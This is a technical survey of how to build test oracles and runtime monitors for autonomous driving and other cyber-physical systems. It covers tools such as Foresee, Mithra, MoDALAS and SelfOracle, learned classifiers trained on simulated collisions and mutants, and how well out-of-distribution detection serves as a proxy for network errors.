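These methods give each run a single score. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the most dangerous moments within runs that ended safely. A car that crosses a junction just before another vehicle arrives has passed the test, but the other vehicle might have hit it at a slightly higher speed.

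The tool Foresee starts from the recording of a safe run. It picks out vehicles that came within 10 metres of the car under test and pedestrians who came within 50 metres, and checks whether their paths crossed the car's path. For those whose paths did not cross it, Foresee forecasts where the car would have gone with a slightly different speed or turning rate, and checks whether any forecast path comes within 2 metres of the vehicle or pedestrian. It ranks the risky moments, cuts out a few seconds around each of the top ones, and runs four altered versions of each clip, which replace a nearby vehicle with a different model or change its steering.

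Naziri and colleagues tested two driving systems, InterFuser and TransFuser, in the Carla simulator. They compared Foresee with random choice of clips and with SelfOracle, which looks for camera images unlike those in its training data. All three used the same alterations, 10-second clips and up to four clips per run. For InterFuser, the researchers also tried a clip around every second of every run. The collisions are averages over three repetitions:

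| How the clips were chosen | Collisions, InterFuser | Collisions, TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 |
| Every second | 233 | not tried |

Across the two systems, Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice and 38% more than SelfOracle. It found 40% as many as the exhaustive search in about a tenth of the time (6.4 hours instead of 66.5). Most of the gain came from InterFuser. For TransFuser, the difference from random choice was very small by the paper's measure, and choosing the vehicles that came close found 34 collisions, although this took about twice as many clips.

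Foresee also found failures missed by DriveFuzz, a whole-run search tool that alters complete driving scenes. DriveFuzz found 33 failures in InterFuser over two rounds, and Foresee found another 31 in the runs where DriveFuzz had found none.

The number of collisions doesn't show how many were the car's fault. About three quarters of those that Foresee found were sideways collisions with other vehicles, and one of its alterations gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle from the simulator's full range. Naziri and colleagues check that a replacement vehicle fits into the surrounding traffic, but a vehicle that suddenly swerves may leave the car no way to avoid a collision.

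### Invalid and unstable tests

Searches for low robustness tend to produce unavoidable collisions. In the cut-in example, a gap of 3 metres has a robustness of −7, so it counts as a much worse failure than a gap of 9 metres. But at this speed difference, the United Nations regulation on lane keeping doesn't require the car to avoid a collision if the other vehicle cuts in less than about 4 metres ahead. The cross-entropy search will move towards gaps this small if it continues. Testers can prevent this by limiting the range of inputs. Litton and colleagues instead accept a collision only if a slightly different path of the other vehicle would have avoided it, which excludes what they call suicide manoeuvres.

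A test can also put the system in conditions it wasn't designed for. Jodat, Gaaloul and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Test Validators for Flaky Cyber-Physical System Simulators*, give the example of an aircraft autopilot that must reach a set altitude within 500 seconds. The aircraft can't climb if the test never provides enough engine power, however good the autopilot is. If the test never switches the autopilot on, the requirement holds trivially, so the pass isn't evidence that the autopilot works.

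Many simulators also give different results when testers repeat the same test. Such tests are called flaky. Jodat and colleagues ran 100 or 200 tests ten times each on several systems, and counted a test as flaky unless all ten runs gave the same verdict:

| System | Flaky tests |
|---|---|
| Aircraft autopilot | 0% |
| Conventional driving controller on a simple road | 1.5% |
| Network router | 11% |
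| Neural network driving on a simple road | 33% |
| Conventional driving controller in a town, four requirements | 21% to 79% |

The driving simulations can vary between runs because the timing between the simulator and the controller isn't always the same, so the controller receives slightly different images. In the town, other vehicles and traffic lights add variation. A test that fails in 20% of its runs will pass three times in a row about half the time. Search makes this problem worse, because a generator that keeps the lowest scores also keeps runs that scored low by chance. Testers should therefore repeat a failing test before they report it, and record how often it fails.

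### Predicting the verdict from the input

Jodat and colleagues try to avoid running uninformative tests. Their test validators are sets of rules that predict "pass" or "fail" from the input alone. For the router, one rule predicts poor service if the three high-priority classes of traffic together exceed 372 megabits per second. If no rule applies to a test, the validator makes no prediction and the testers run the test.

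The rules come from tests that have already run. The best method was genetic programming, which starts with random conditions and repeatedly combines and alters the ones that score best. The most successful score for a "fail" rule was the Ochiai formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{c_f}{\sqrt{F\,(c_f + c_p)}}$$

where $F$ is the number of failing tests in the training data, and $c_f$ and $c_p$ are the numbers of failing and passing tests that meet the rule's condition. Suppose 40 tests failed. A rule that covers 30 of them and 10 passing tests scores 0.75, while a rule that covers only 5 failing tests and no passing ones scores about 0.35. However, the broader rule is right for only 75% of the tests it covers. Jodat and colleagues call this percentage the rule's confidence and discard rules below a chosen threshold.

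For rules with a confidence above 90%, the researchers report an average accuracy of 89%, which appears to leave out tests without a prediction. The best method's accuracy was 60% when those tests were counted as errors and the results were averaged over all thresholds from 50% to 100%. With the 90% threshold, the validators wrongly predicted a pass for a failing test in less than 3% of cases. They made predictions for about 80% of the lane-keeping tests on the simple road and 30% of the tests of distance to other vehicles in town, so testers could skip those simulations. Flaky results in the training data changed the accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average. The method saves time overall only if the skipped simulations would have taken longer than generating the training data, for which the researchers set aside a month.

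Skipping tests that the rules predict will fail is riskier than these figures suggest. One rule for the driving network predicts that the car will leave its lane if the road turns by more than 15 degrees. Jodat and colleagues treat such rules as descriptions of the system's operating limits. But if the car is supposed to handle such bends, the rule describes a fault, and a validator that removes these tests will hide it. The training data can't show whether a rule describes a limit or a fault, because it records only what the system did. Two graduate students compared 160 high-confidence rules with standards, handbooks and published research, and judged that 80% matched these sources and none contradicted them. An engineer still has to make that comparison for each new system before using the rules to skip tests.

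### Searching with a flawed oracle

Falsification uses the oracle to guide every choice of test, so it finds flaws in the oracle as readily as flaws in the system. In Kane, Fuhrman and Koopman's cruise control study, a rule gave a false alarm when the radar picked up a new vehicle and the recorded distance jumped. A random generator would trigger such a false alarm occasionally, but a generator that searches for low robustness would look for larger and larger jumps, and might return many "failures" in which the car drove correctly.

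An oracle that misses failures can steer the search away from them. If the oracle relies on the car's own pedestrian detector, a missed pedestrian can raise the run's robustness, so the generator will treat the most dangerous runs as the safest and stop exploring similar situations.

A test generator that selects tests by a flawed score can find failures less often than random testing, as happened on the engine benchmark in the WOGAN experiments. WOGAN's analyser predicted robustness poorly for tests close to failure, so it rejected many tests that would have failed. With the analyser, 42% of the samples contained a failure. When Peltomäki and Porres drew tests from the same kind of trained network without the analyser, 96% did. Random testing, which uses no score, reached 90%.

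## Oracles trained on examples of correct and incorrect runs

A search for failures produces many runs, some of which went wrong. Developers can use these runs to train a learned oracle, a model that judges new runs. Nobody then has to write down what correct behaviour is, but each training run needs a label, "correct" or "incorrect", and the oracle will learn any mistakes in the labels.

Researchers have tried training oracles on example runs since at least 2002. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (Fontes and Gay, 2021) reviews 22 studies published up to 2020. Twelve trained a model to predict a program's correct output, six to find metamorphic relations, and only four to give a verdict directly. Most of the programs tested were very simple. Five studies used one that classifies a triangle by the lengths of its sides.

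Fontes and Gay also point out that labels are hard to get. A model that gives verdicts must learn from many failing runs as well as passing ones. An existing oracle that can label the runs reduces the need for a learned one, and people label slowly and make mistakes as they tire. Developers who already have a large collection of failures have presumably fixed the faults behind them.

### A classifier in place of a formula

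*Lightweight Verification and Validation of Cyberphysical Systems Using Machine-Learned Correctness Properties* (Drusinsky, Litton and Michael, 2022) proposed replacing the written property with a classifier. This classifier, called a machine-learned correctness property, is trained on traces to decide whether a system meets a given requirement. Like a temporal logic formula, it takes a trace and returns a verdict. Litton and colleagues then built one for lane changes, and the group returned to the idea in *Machine-Learned Correctness Properties, Runtime Verification, and Advance-Warning Oracles for Autonomous Systems* (2024).

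Litton and colleagues give three reasons for preferring a trained classifier to formal properties. Writing formal properties takes specialist expertise, whereas ordinary developers can train a classifier. A trained model is already a program, so nobody has to translate a requirement into code. The training data can also include anything the simulator can produce, such as interactions with the surroundings that would be awkward to describe in a formula.

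The first reason is the most convincing. Litton (2024), in a thesis with the same title as the 2022 article, calls writing formal specifications complex and error-prone even for experts, and VALU3S's faulty voltage formula is a good example. The problem is worse for learned components. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, notes that researchers have addressed particular properties, such as fairness, but that specifying correct behaviour in general remains hard.

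The drawback of a trained oracle is that nobody can read the property it checks. An engineer who thinks the 3-second rule for cut-ins is too strict can see the 3 and change it to a 4. A trained classifier may contain thousands of numbers, none of which has such a clear meaning. Litton and colleagues address this by building the training data from a real incident, so people know what kind of behaviour the examples represent. An engineer then knows what the classifier was supposed to learn, but it may have learned something else.

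### Searching for pairs of paths

In the incident, which Zoox reported in September 2019, a self-driving car misjudged a vehicle cutting into its lane, and the human driver took over. California requires companies testing on public roads to report such takeovers. Litton and colleagues argue that these reports are a good source of requirements because fairly mature cars rarely make mistakes in ordinary driving, so a takeover usually means that something unusual or critical happened. Their requirement is roughly that an alert should be raised when a vehicle in the lane to the right is making a lane change that will cause a collision with the self-driving car.

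To learn this, a classifier needs examples of collisions, preferably ones that are hard to tell apart from safe lane changes. The examples were found in the Carla simulator with a modified version of the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples inputs and refits the sampling distribution to the best ones. The simulation has three vehicles: the self-driving car, a vehicle that changes lanes, and a third that can push into the lane-changer's path and force it into the car.

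The search places the lane-changer's positions on a grid, in which each cell is about as long as a vehicle and half as wide as a lane. It looks for two paths at once. One must miss the self-driving car and the other must hit it, but the two must be nearly identical. Each candidate pair gets a score, and lower is better:

$$S = 3C + 2G + 2D + V + R$$

- $C$ is lower for shorter paths.
- $G$ keeps the speeds positive.
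- $D$ is lower when the two paths are closer together.
- $V$ is lower when the paths differ from those already in the dataset, ideally by about two standard deviations from their average.
- $R$ is zero if the pair meets the fixed conditions (one path collides, the other doesn't, and both avoid obstacles) and extremely large otherwise.

Each successful search adds one pair to the dataset. The term $V$ then pushes the next search towards a different kind of collision.

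The pairs of nearly identical paths with different labels force a classifier to use finer differences. If the dataset contained only violent collisions and calm motorway driving, a classifier could separate them by a crude sign, such as a sudden sideways movement. It would score well but still be wrong about a gentle lane change that ends in a collision.

Litton and colleagues also added paths further from the boundary between safe and unsafe. Routine paths come from the distributions before the search changed them, and none ends in a collision. Variants come from the same final distributions as the pairs but differ more from each other, and include both safe paths and collisions. The complete dataset had 770 safe paths and 210 collisions.

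For each path, the classifier receives the relative positions, speeds and accelerations of the vehicles every 0.2 seconds, from 3 seconds before the collision to 1 second before it. The data has to end before the collision because a distance of zero between the vehicles would reveal the outcome. A safe path has no collision, so its data covers the same moments as the colliding path it is paired with. From these two seconds of data, the classifier has to predict whether a collision will happen one second after the data ends.

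### How well the classifiers did

The researchers compared three types of classifier. A random forest classifies by a vote among decision trees. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. A long short-term memory network is a recurrent neural network that processes the readings in order and retains information about earlier ones.

Recall is the share of collisions that a classifier predicts, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The last two columns show what these rates would mean for a set of 210 collisions and 770 safe paths:

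| Classifier | Recall | Precision | F1 | Training time | Missed collisions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.25 s | 2 | 11 |
| Support vector machine | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.32 s | 46 | 20 |
| Recurrent network | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 46.5 s | 4 | 20 |

The random forest did best and trained on a laptop in a quarter of a second, while the recurrent network needed a computing cluster. Collisions make up 21% of this dataset, far more than in real traffic, so precision would be much lower on the road.

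These results are for an alarm that comes one second before the collision. Litton and colleagues also tried lead times of up to five seconds. The F1 scores fell on average as the lead time grew, but the random forest and the recurrent network still had considerable predictive power at five seconds. This is surprising, because a human driver might not have decided to change lanes by then. In the simulation, the generator fixes the lane-changer's path in advance, so the classifiers may have partly learned how the search constructs collisions.

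Two further tests used kinds of path that the random forest had not seen in training. In one, a random forest trained only on the pairs misjudged one of 520 routine paths. But none of the routine paths ends in a collision, so a classifier that always predicted "no collision" would have got all 520 right.

The test on variants is better evidence because the variants include collisions. The forest, again trained only on the pairs, reached a recall of 0.95, a precision of 0.99 and an F1 score of 0.97. It missed 5% of the collisions, compared with 1% in the main experiment, so the researchers concluded that variants are worth including in the training data. However, the variants came from the same simulator and distributions as the pairs. Litton and colleagues acknowledge that their data may still have too little variety, and suggest adding weather, road friction, lighting, different junctions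 and other road users such as pedestrians.

### What the classifier adds to a collision check

The labels in this experiment come from a simple oracle that checks whether the two vehicles touched. Once a simulated run is over, that oracle is always right by the experiment's definition, so the classifier can improve on it only by giving a verdict earlier. Litton and colleagues want an earlier verdict because it could give a backup driver or the car itself time to react.

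A learned oracle could provide a new standard if its labels captured more than a simple check can. Litton and colleagues suggest that an insurer could train a classifier on recordings of normal and risky human driving, then use it to measure how often a self-driving car takes risks. But someone would have to decide which recordings show risky driving, which is the kind of labelling work that Fontes and Gay describe.

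Their other insurance example is less convincing. A self-driving car swerves to avoid a vehicle entering its lane and hits a guardrail. The insurer runs the classifier on the log and finds that a collision was imminent one second before the swerve. Litton and colleagues suggest this would show that the other vehicle was at fault. However, the training labels record only whether a collision followed, not who caused it. They also depend on how the simulated self-driving car drove. A car that braked earlier would have avoided some of the collisions, so a major software update could make the classifier's predictions wrong.

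The data in the experiment was also unrealistically accurate, because the positions and speeds came straight from the simulator without sensor errors. Litton and colleagues say that they left out sensor uncertainty on purpose, that their approach suits roads where vehicles send each other their positions, and that future work could use realistic sensors. The results therefore don't show how the classifier would perform when the car's own perception is wrong.

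It is also unclear when the classifier should run. In the experiment, the two seconds of data always ended exactly one second before a collision, or at the matching moment in a safe path. On a road, nobody knows in advance whether or when a collision will happen. Litton and colleagues propose a trigger, such as another vehicle coming close, but this only determines when to start the classifier.

If the classifier runs five times a second for ten seconds, it gives 50 verdicts on a single encounter, most of them at moments unlike those it was trained on. The forest's results imply a false alarm rate of about 1.4% on safe paths. If each of the 50 verdicts had that error rate and the errors were independent, about half of all safe encounters would cause at least one false alarm. The real figure would probably be lower because successive verdicts share most of their data, but the experiment didn't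 measure it. A forecast with a statistical guarantee would also have to account for repeated verdicts.

### Labels from planted faults

If a system rarely fails, developers can introduce faults to get examples of incorrect runs. Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018) did this in *Learning from Mutants* with a simulator of a small water purification plant in Singapore. They wanted an oracle that could detect attacks on the plant's control programs or network.

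The researchers created 700 mutants, copies of the control software with one small random change each, such as "and" replaced by "or". They ran the original and the mutants for 30 simulated minutes from 20 starting states, recording the water levels in five tanks every 5 milliseconds. The classifier takes as input the levels at one moment and the levels 250 milliseconds later, so it can classify whether the water is rising or falling as it should.

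Chen and colleagues checked every pair of readings from a mutant before labelling it "abnormal", because only 91 of the 700 mutants ever changed the water levels, and even those often behaved normally until the altered line ran. They started the original program from the first reading, ran it for 250 milliseconds and compared the result with the second reading. If the two differed, they labelled the pair "abnormal". Otherwise they discarded it.

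This works well in their simulator because the same starting state always gives the same result. On a real plant, or in one of the driving simulators with flaky tests, somebody would have to decide how large a difference counts as abnormal.

The best classifier, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, labelled 91% of the held-out pairs correctly. It recognised 99.3% of the normal pairs and 82.8% of the abnormal ones. Accuracy rose with the number of mutants, from 63% with 300 mutants, of which 23 had any effect, to about 90% with 500, where it levelled off.

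Chen and colleagues then tried 55 attacks, and the classifier detected 47:

| Type of attack | Attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor readings or commands sent over the network | 15 | 15 |
| New random changes to the control software | 40 | 32 |

Two of the network attacks took longer to detect. In these, the attacker changed a reported water level by only 1 millimetre per second, and nothing unusual happened in the tanks until the controller opened a valve or started a pump in response. The eight missed attacks seem to have produced water levels too close to normal to detect.

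Chen and colleagues counted an attack as detected if the classifier flagged more than 85% of the pairs after the attack began or, for the two slow attacks, after the valve or pump changed. A monitor that reported every flagged pair would raise more than one false alarm per second, because the classifier wrongly flags about 0.7% of normal pairs and the plant produces 200 pairs a second. As in the lane-change study, the experimenters knew when to start counting. A monitor in operation could instead apply a threshold to the last few seconds, but that would be a different test from the one they ran.

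The method assumes that small random changes to the code resemble real faults or attacks. An attacker who understands the plant breaks this assumption by choosing a change that random mutation would be unlikely to produce. The normal runs also have to cover all normal behaviour, or the classifier may report an attack when the plant legitimately starts with an unusual combination of water levels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also assume that the monitor gets the true water levels even while the attacker is sending false ones to the controller.

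The most important assumption is that the original program is correct. If it sometimes lets a tank overflow, those overflows will enter the training data as normal behaviour. The assumption is even harder to defend for a learned component. Engineers can plant faults in the code around a pedestrian detector, but its most worrying errors come from training, so the unmodified detector makes them too.

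### Labels from clusters of runs

In *Mithra*, Afzal, Le Goues and Timperley present a tool of the same name that doesn't need runs labelled correct or incorrect. It groups similar runs into clusters and treats common behaviour as correct. They tested it mainly on ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software used in more than a million vehicles, with a simulated quadcopter.

Mithra first splits the flight logs by command, such as "take off" or "fly to this point". For each command, it makes rough clusters from simplified logs, splits those clusters using the full data, and merges similar ones. To compare runs of different lengths, it uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of each run to find the best match. A slow take-off and a fast one can therefore end up in the same cluster.

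Mithra can find distinct correct behaviours that nobody specified in advance. According to ArduPilot's documentation, one command makes the aircraft fly to a location and wait there, but if the latitude and longitude are both zero, the aircraft should wait where it is. Mithra found a separate cluster for each case.

To judge a new run, Mithra finds the closest cluster and measures the distance $d$ from the run to the cluster's centre. It gives the verdict "erroneous" if the cluster contains fewer than five runs, or if

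$$d > \mu + \theta\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances within the cluster. The number $\theta$ controls how unusual a run may be before Mithra rejects it, and the main results use 1.5. With a mean distance of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, for example, the limit would be 13.

Afzal and colleagues trained Mithra on 2,500 random missions. They tested it on 233 correct runs and 233 erroneous ones caused by 24 bugs taken from or modelled on ArduPilot's history. Mithra's median accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 50% for guessing and 57.8% for an earlier method that looks for abrupt changes. Its recall was 56.0% and its precision 74.7%, so it missed nearly half of the erroneous runs and flagged roughly a fifth of the correct ones.

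The averages combine very different results for individual bugs. Mithra detected four of the bugs in every erroneous run but another in only 15%. It did better on a simulated model racing car, with an accuracy of 81.0%, although the bugs there were artificial and the car had only one command to follow.

Mithra's central assumption is that errors are rare. Afzal and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for mature software, because users would quickly report a fault that affected common behaviour. However, a correct emergency manoeuvre that appears in only two training runs looks like an error, and a fault that appears in hundreds looks like correct behaviour. The second case is a serious concern for learned components, because a network that never detects a certain kind of trailer will make the same mistake every time it encounters one.

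Mithra can also accept the right behaviour in the wrong situation. Suppose the aircraft has a special way of flying in strong wind, and the training runs include many examples of it. If a bug makes the aircraft fly that way in calm weather, the run fits the cluster and passes because the logs don't record the wind. A similar problem arises if the aircraft climbs to 10 metres after a command to climb to 4. To catch this, the researchers had to know that the difference between the commanded and actual altitude mattered and add it to the data by hand, though they didn't have to specify that it should shrink to zero.

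Training only on good runs removes one of these problems, since there are no frequent errors to learn. Katz, Hutchison and colleagues, in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, built clusters from runs without known safety violations. Instead of the robot's movements, they recorded low-level activity such as memory use and the number of instructions the program executed. They tested three recording tools on two simulated robots and compared the verdicts with hand-written safety rules:

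| Robot | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms, as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Small research robot | 44% to 100% | 0% to 45% |
| Commercial warehouse robot | 11% to 50% | 25% to 50% |

The best tool detected half of the unsafe runs on the commercial robot, whereas waiting for the program to crash would have caught 6%. But Katz and colleagues point out that their method can't detect a violation that shows up only in data values. For example, a robot that drives too fast may execute much the same instructions as one that keeps to the speed limit.

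### Learned properties that people can read

An oracle learned from runs can still be readable. *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jones, Kong and Belta, 2014) presents an algorithm that uses unlabelled runs to construct a signal temporal logic formula describing normal behaviour. Any run that violates the formula counts as an anomaly. One of the paper's example properties concerns how long a train takes to stop if it brakes within 500 metres of a platform at 50 km/h. An engineer can check such a property against the train's requirements and correct it if the training data was misleading.

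The Naval Postgraduate School, where Litton, Drusinsky and Michael did their work, has also proposed learning readable properties. Its method would use genetic programming to generate first-order logic formulas from recorded values of a program's variables.

Simple models can be much less accurate, however. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a support vector machine with a straight boundary, which would have been easier to interpret, labelled only 63% of the pairs correctly, compared with 91% for one with a curved boundary. They attribute the difference to complicated relationships between the sensors. They didn't try temporal formulas, which can describe some patterns over time that a straight boundary can't.

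People can also check a learned oracle by looking at examples instead of formulas. Afzal and colleagues suggest showing developers a few representative runs from each of Mithra's clusters and asking whether the behaviour is correct. Mithra produced an average of about 5.6 clusters for each of the ten ArduPilot commands tested, so developers would judge around 56 clusters instead of 2,500 missions. They could approve a rare but correct manoeuvre, or reject a common fault that they recognise.

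## Oracles that judge whether a learned component can be trusted on its present input

Live camera images have no labels, so a car on the road can't compare its pedestrian detector's output with the right answer. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring surrogates instead, which are measurable signs that a network's output is likely to be good or bad. An oracle based on surrogates judges whether the system should rely on a learned component for its current input, whereas classifiers trained on labelled runs judge what a system did.

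Researchers often run three questions together here. Is the input unfamiliar? Is the component's output wrong? Will the whole system violate a requirement? The answer to any one of them can be "yes" while the other two are "no":

| Situation | Unfamiliar input? | Wrong output? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector trained on dry roads meets snow for the first time and still finds every pedestrian | Yes | No | No |
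| On a dry road, the detector labels a parked van as a lorry, and the car passes it at the same safe distance as it would a van | No | Yes | No |
| On a dry road, a slower car cuts in 9 metres ahead. The detector locates it correctly, but the controller brakes late and the gap falls to 1 metre when the minimum is 2 | No | No | Yes |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the difference between "unfamiliar" and "wrong" precise. If $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer for an input $x$, the scope of a network $f$ is the set of inputs it gets right:

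$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A learned component's scope is the set of inputs for which its output is correct, so its output is wrong for any input outside that set. An input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, when it doesn't come from the same distribution as the training data. Two networks trained on the same images usually have different scopes, although the same inputs are unfamiliar to both. Whether the system violates a requirement also depends on the controller, the speed and the surrounding traffic.

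### Behaviour oracles

A behaviour oracle is a learned model that predicts how a learned component will perform in the present conditions. Langford and Cheng introduced the idea with a tool called Enlil. *MoDALAS* (2021), by Langford and colleagues, builds behaviour oracles into a framework that checks during operation whether a system can rely on its learned components to meet its goals.

Their example is a rover about a metre long that drives around a construction site. A neural network detects people and objects in its camera images, but it learned mostly from images of clear weather. Enlil builds the behaviour oracle in three steps:

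1. It adds simulated rain, dust clouds or lens flares to ordinary images. An evolutionary search varies each condition, e.g. the density and intensity of the dust, to find examples that affect the detector to different degrees.
2. For each example, it measures the detector's recall (the share of objects it finds) on a set of labelled images, with and without the added condition.
3. It trains a second neural network to predict, from a camera image alone, which condition is present and how much it harms the detector.

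Nobody has to label any new images, because Enlil adds the dust to images that already have labels. The prediction falls into one of three categories, and the engineers decide what the rover should do in each:

| Drop in the detector's recall | Category | Rover's response |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Little impact | Drives normally |
| 5% to 10% | Degraded | Slows down and keeps further away from objects |
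| More than 10% | Compromised | Stops |

A goal model connects the prediction to the response. It is a tree with the rover's overall goal at the top, and each goal splits into smaller ones, down to conditions that a program can evaluate, such as a minimum distance from objects. The tree also contains events that threaten a goal, including "the detector is degraded", each with a further goal for dealing with it. MoDALAS turns the tree into a single logical formula and re-evaluates it whenever the rover's state changes.

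If a lorry raises a cloud of dust in front of the rover, the behaviour oracle's prediction changes to "degraded". The rover is still driving at full speed, so the goal attached to that threat isn't met and the formula becomes false. MoDALAS looks for a stored tactic that matches the threat and carries it out by changing two settings of the route planner, the maximum speed and the minimum distance from objects. When the dust settles, MoDALAS restores the old values. If sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the camera, the prediction is "compromised" and MoDALAS sets the maximum speed to zero. Engineers can change any of these responses without retraining the oracle.

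Goals can also be partly met, which stops the rover from reacting to tiny deviations. The tyre pressure goal scores 1 at 221 kPa and falls steadily to 0 at 14 kPa above or below that pressure. A goal that needs both enough tyre pressure and enough friction gets the lower of the two scores, as "and" takes the smaller robustness value in signal temporal logic. In one example, the readings scored 0.95 and 0.80, both above the threshold of 0.5, so the rover carried on. Strict versions of the same goals would have triggered a report of a braking problem.

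These proof-of-concept scenarios show that a prediction can trigger the right manoeuvre, but they don't measure how often the oracle predicts the wrong category or how many accidents the rover avoids. The categories also describe averages over many images, so a 4% drop in recall counts as "little impact" even if an additional missed object is a person in front of the rover. Because the oracle predicts only the drop in recall, it would also report "little impact" in clear weather for a detector that always misses a fifth of pedestrians.

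The oracle is also limited to learning from conditions that someone thought to simulate, so an oracle trained on rain, dust and lens flares has no examples of snow.

### Reconstruction error

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a tool that learns only from normal driving because unexpected conditions are by definition unknown during training. If developers had known about them, they would have used them to train a better network.

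It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. An autoencoder trained on sunny roads rebuilds sunny roads well and a snowstorm badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original image $x$ and those of the rebuilt image $x'$:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

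where $n$ is the number of pixel values. To decide how large an error is too large, SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) to the errors from normal driving. The developers choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the curve gives the matching threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is about 0.038. Only 1% of normal images should have an error above about 0.065, which becomes the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. During driving, SelfOracle averages the errors of several recent images, so that one odd image doesn't set off an alarm.

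Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in 72 simulations with three driving networks on three tracks, in normal conditions and in seven combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog. Nobody knows the ideal steering angle in a new situation, so they defined a misbehaviour as the car leaving the road or hitting something. SelfOracle predicted 77% of misbehaviours, up to 6 seconds in advance, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

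False alarms were much more common in the unusual conditions. For the driving network DAVE-2, one version of SelfOracle with a 5% threshold warned of 149 of 196 misbehaviours, but it also raised 304 alarms that no misbehaviour followed. It flagged 13% of the uneventful three-second periods in unusual conditions and 4% of those in normal conditions. In many of the false alarms, SelfOracle had therefore probably detected strange weather correctly, but the car still drove well.

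*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the main criticism of SelfOracle, which is that its autoencoder shares only its training images with the driving network. It would therefore raise the same alarms on the same road for a good driving network and a bad one. Other monitors avoid this by using signals from the network itself.

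### Uncertainty and neuron activations

The simplest such signal is the confidence score that many networks attach to their answers, but Stocco and colleagues consider it unreliable for networks as complex as those that drive cars. A common alternative is an ensemble. Developers train several copies of a network from different random starting points, run them all on the same image, and measure how much their answers vary. With steering angles from five copies, the results might be:

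| Image | Five steering angles (degrees) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Fog | −8, 4, 11, 0, 3 | 2.0 | 6.2 |

The averages are almost the same, so the steering command alone wouldn't show that anything was wrong in the fog. Dropout gives a similar measure from a single network. The system runs the network several times on the same image, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time, and measures the spread of the answers. This avoids training several networks, but both methods multiply the computation needed for each image. Like majority votes between models, they also miss errors that all the answers share.

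Monitors can also check for unusual activity inside the network. Outside-the-Box, one of six monitors that Guérin and colleagues tested, records the activation of each neuron in one of the network's last layers on its training images. For each class, such as "cat", it stores every neuron's lowest and highest activation. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. For example, the range for "cat" might be 0.2 to 0.9 for one neuron and 1.1 to 2.0 for another. If a new image produces activations of 0.5 and 2.6 and the network classifies it as "cat", the monitor rejects the classification because 2.6 is outside the second neuron's range.

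A few odd training images can make a box much too large. One network in the study misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and many of these had activations far from the rest of their class. Leaving such images out when building the boxes raised the share of errors detected from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. Even with this change, the monitor missed almost a quarter of the network's errors.

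Object detectors need adapted versions of these methods, because one image can contain many objects and the most dangerous error is missing an object. According to *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for detectors that use laser scans, trimming and rescaling the activation patterns has helped to find missed objects in camera images. *TRIM* also describes a method, related to the behaviour oracle, that uses a detector's internal activity to predict its accuracy on each image.

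### Is unfamiliarity a good stand-in for error?

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers have been testing monitors on the wrong task. Many papers score a monitor by how well it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, assuming that a network is right about familiar images and wrong about unfamiliar ones.

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is unclear. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, the accuracy of one network fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. These figures don't show at which step the images become unfamiliar. A monitor that rejects every image from the first step on would discard many correct answers, including the 80% that are correct at that step.

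Their main experiment measured how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would help. They knew which dataset each image came from, so they simulated the detector by rejecting all the unfamiliar ones. They did this for two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which contained new kinds of object, altered images or deliberate attacks. Even with new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because these were errors on familiar images. New objects should be the easiest case, since a network that knows only cats and dogs is always wrong about a frog. With altered images and attacks, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

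The 7% figure probably understates the problem on a real road, where new objects are rare. If a network gets 6% of 10,000 familiar images wrong, it makes 600 errors. If a test adds 10,000 images of new objects, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 100 images of new objects, it catches 100 of 700, or 14%.

Scoring monitors on how well they detect unfamiliar inputs can also lead engineers to choose the wrong one. Outside-the-Box was clearly the most sensitive of the six monitors to the networks' errors, but it didn't stand out when the researchers scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar images.

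Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs are usually defended on the grounds that they need no examples of failure, and that there are no labels to learn from on the road. This is a good reason to build monitors that way, and Guérin and colleagues don't object to it. The monitors they tested also learn only from the network's training data. But they argue that researchers have labelled test images, and so can and should count how many errors a monitor catches.

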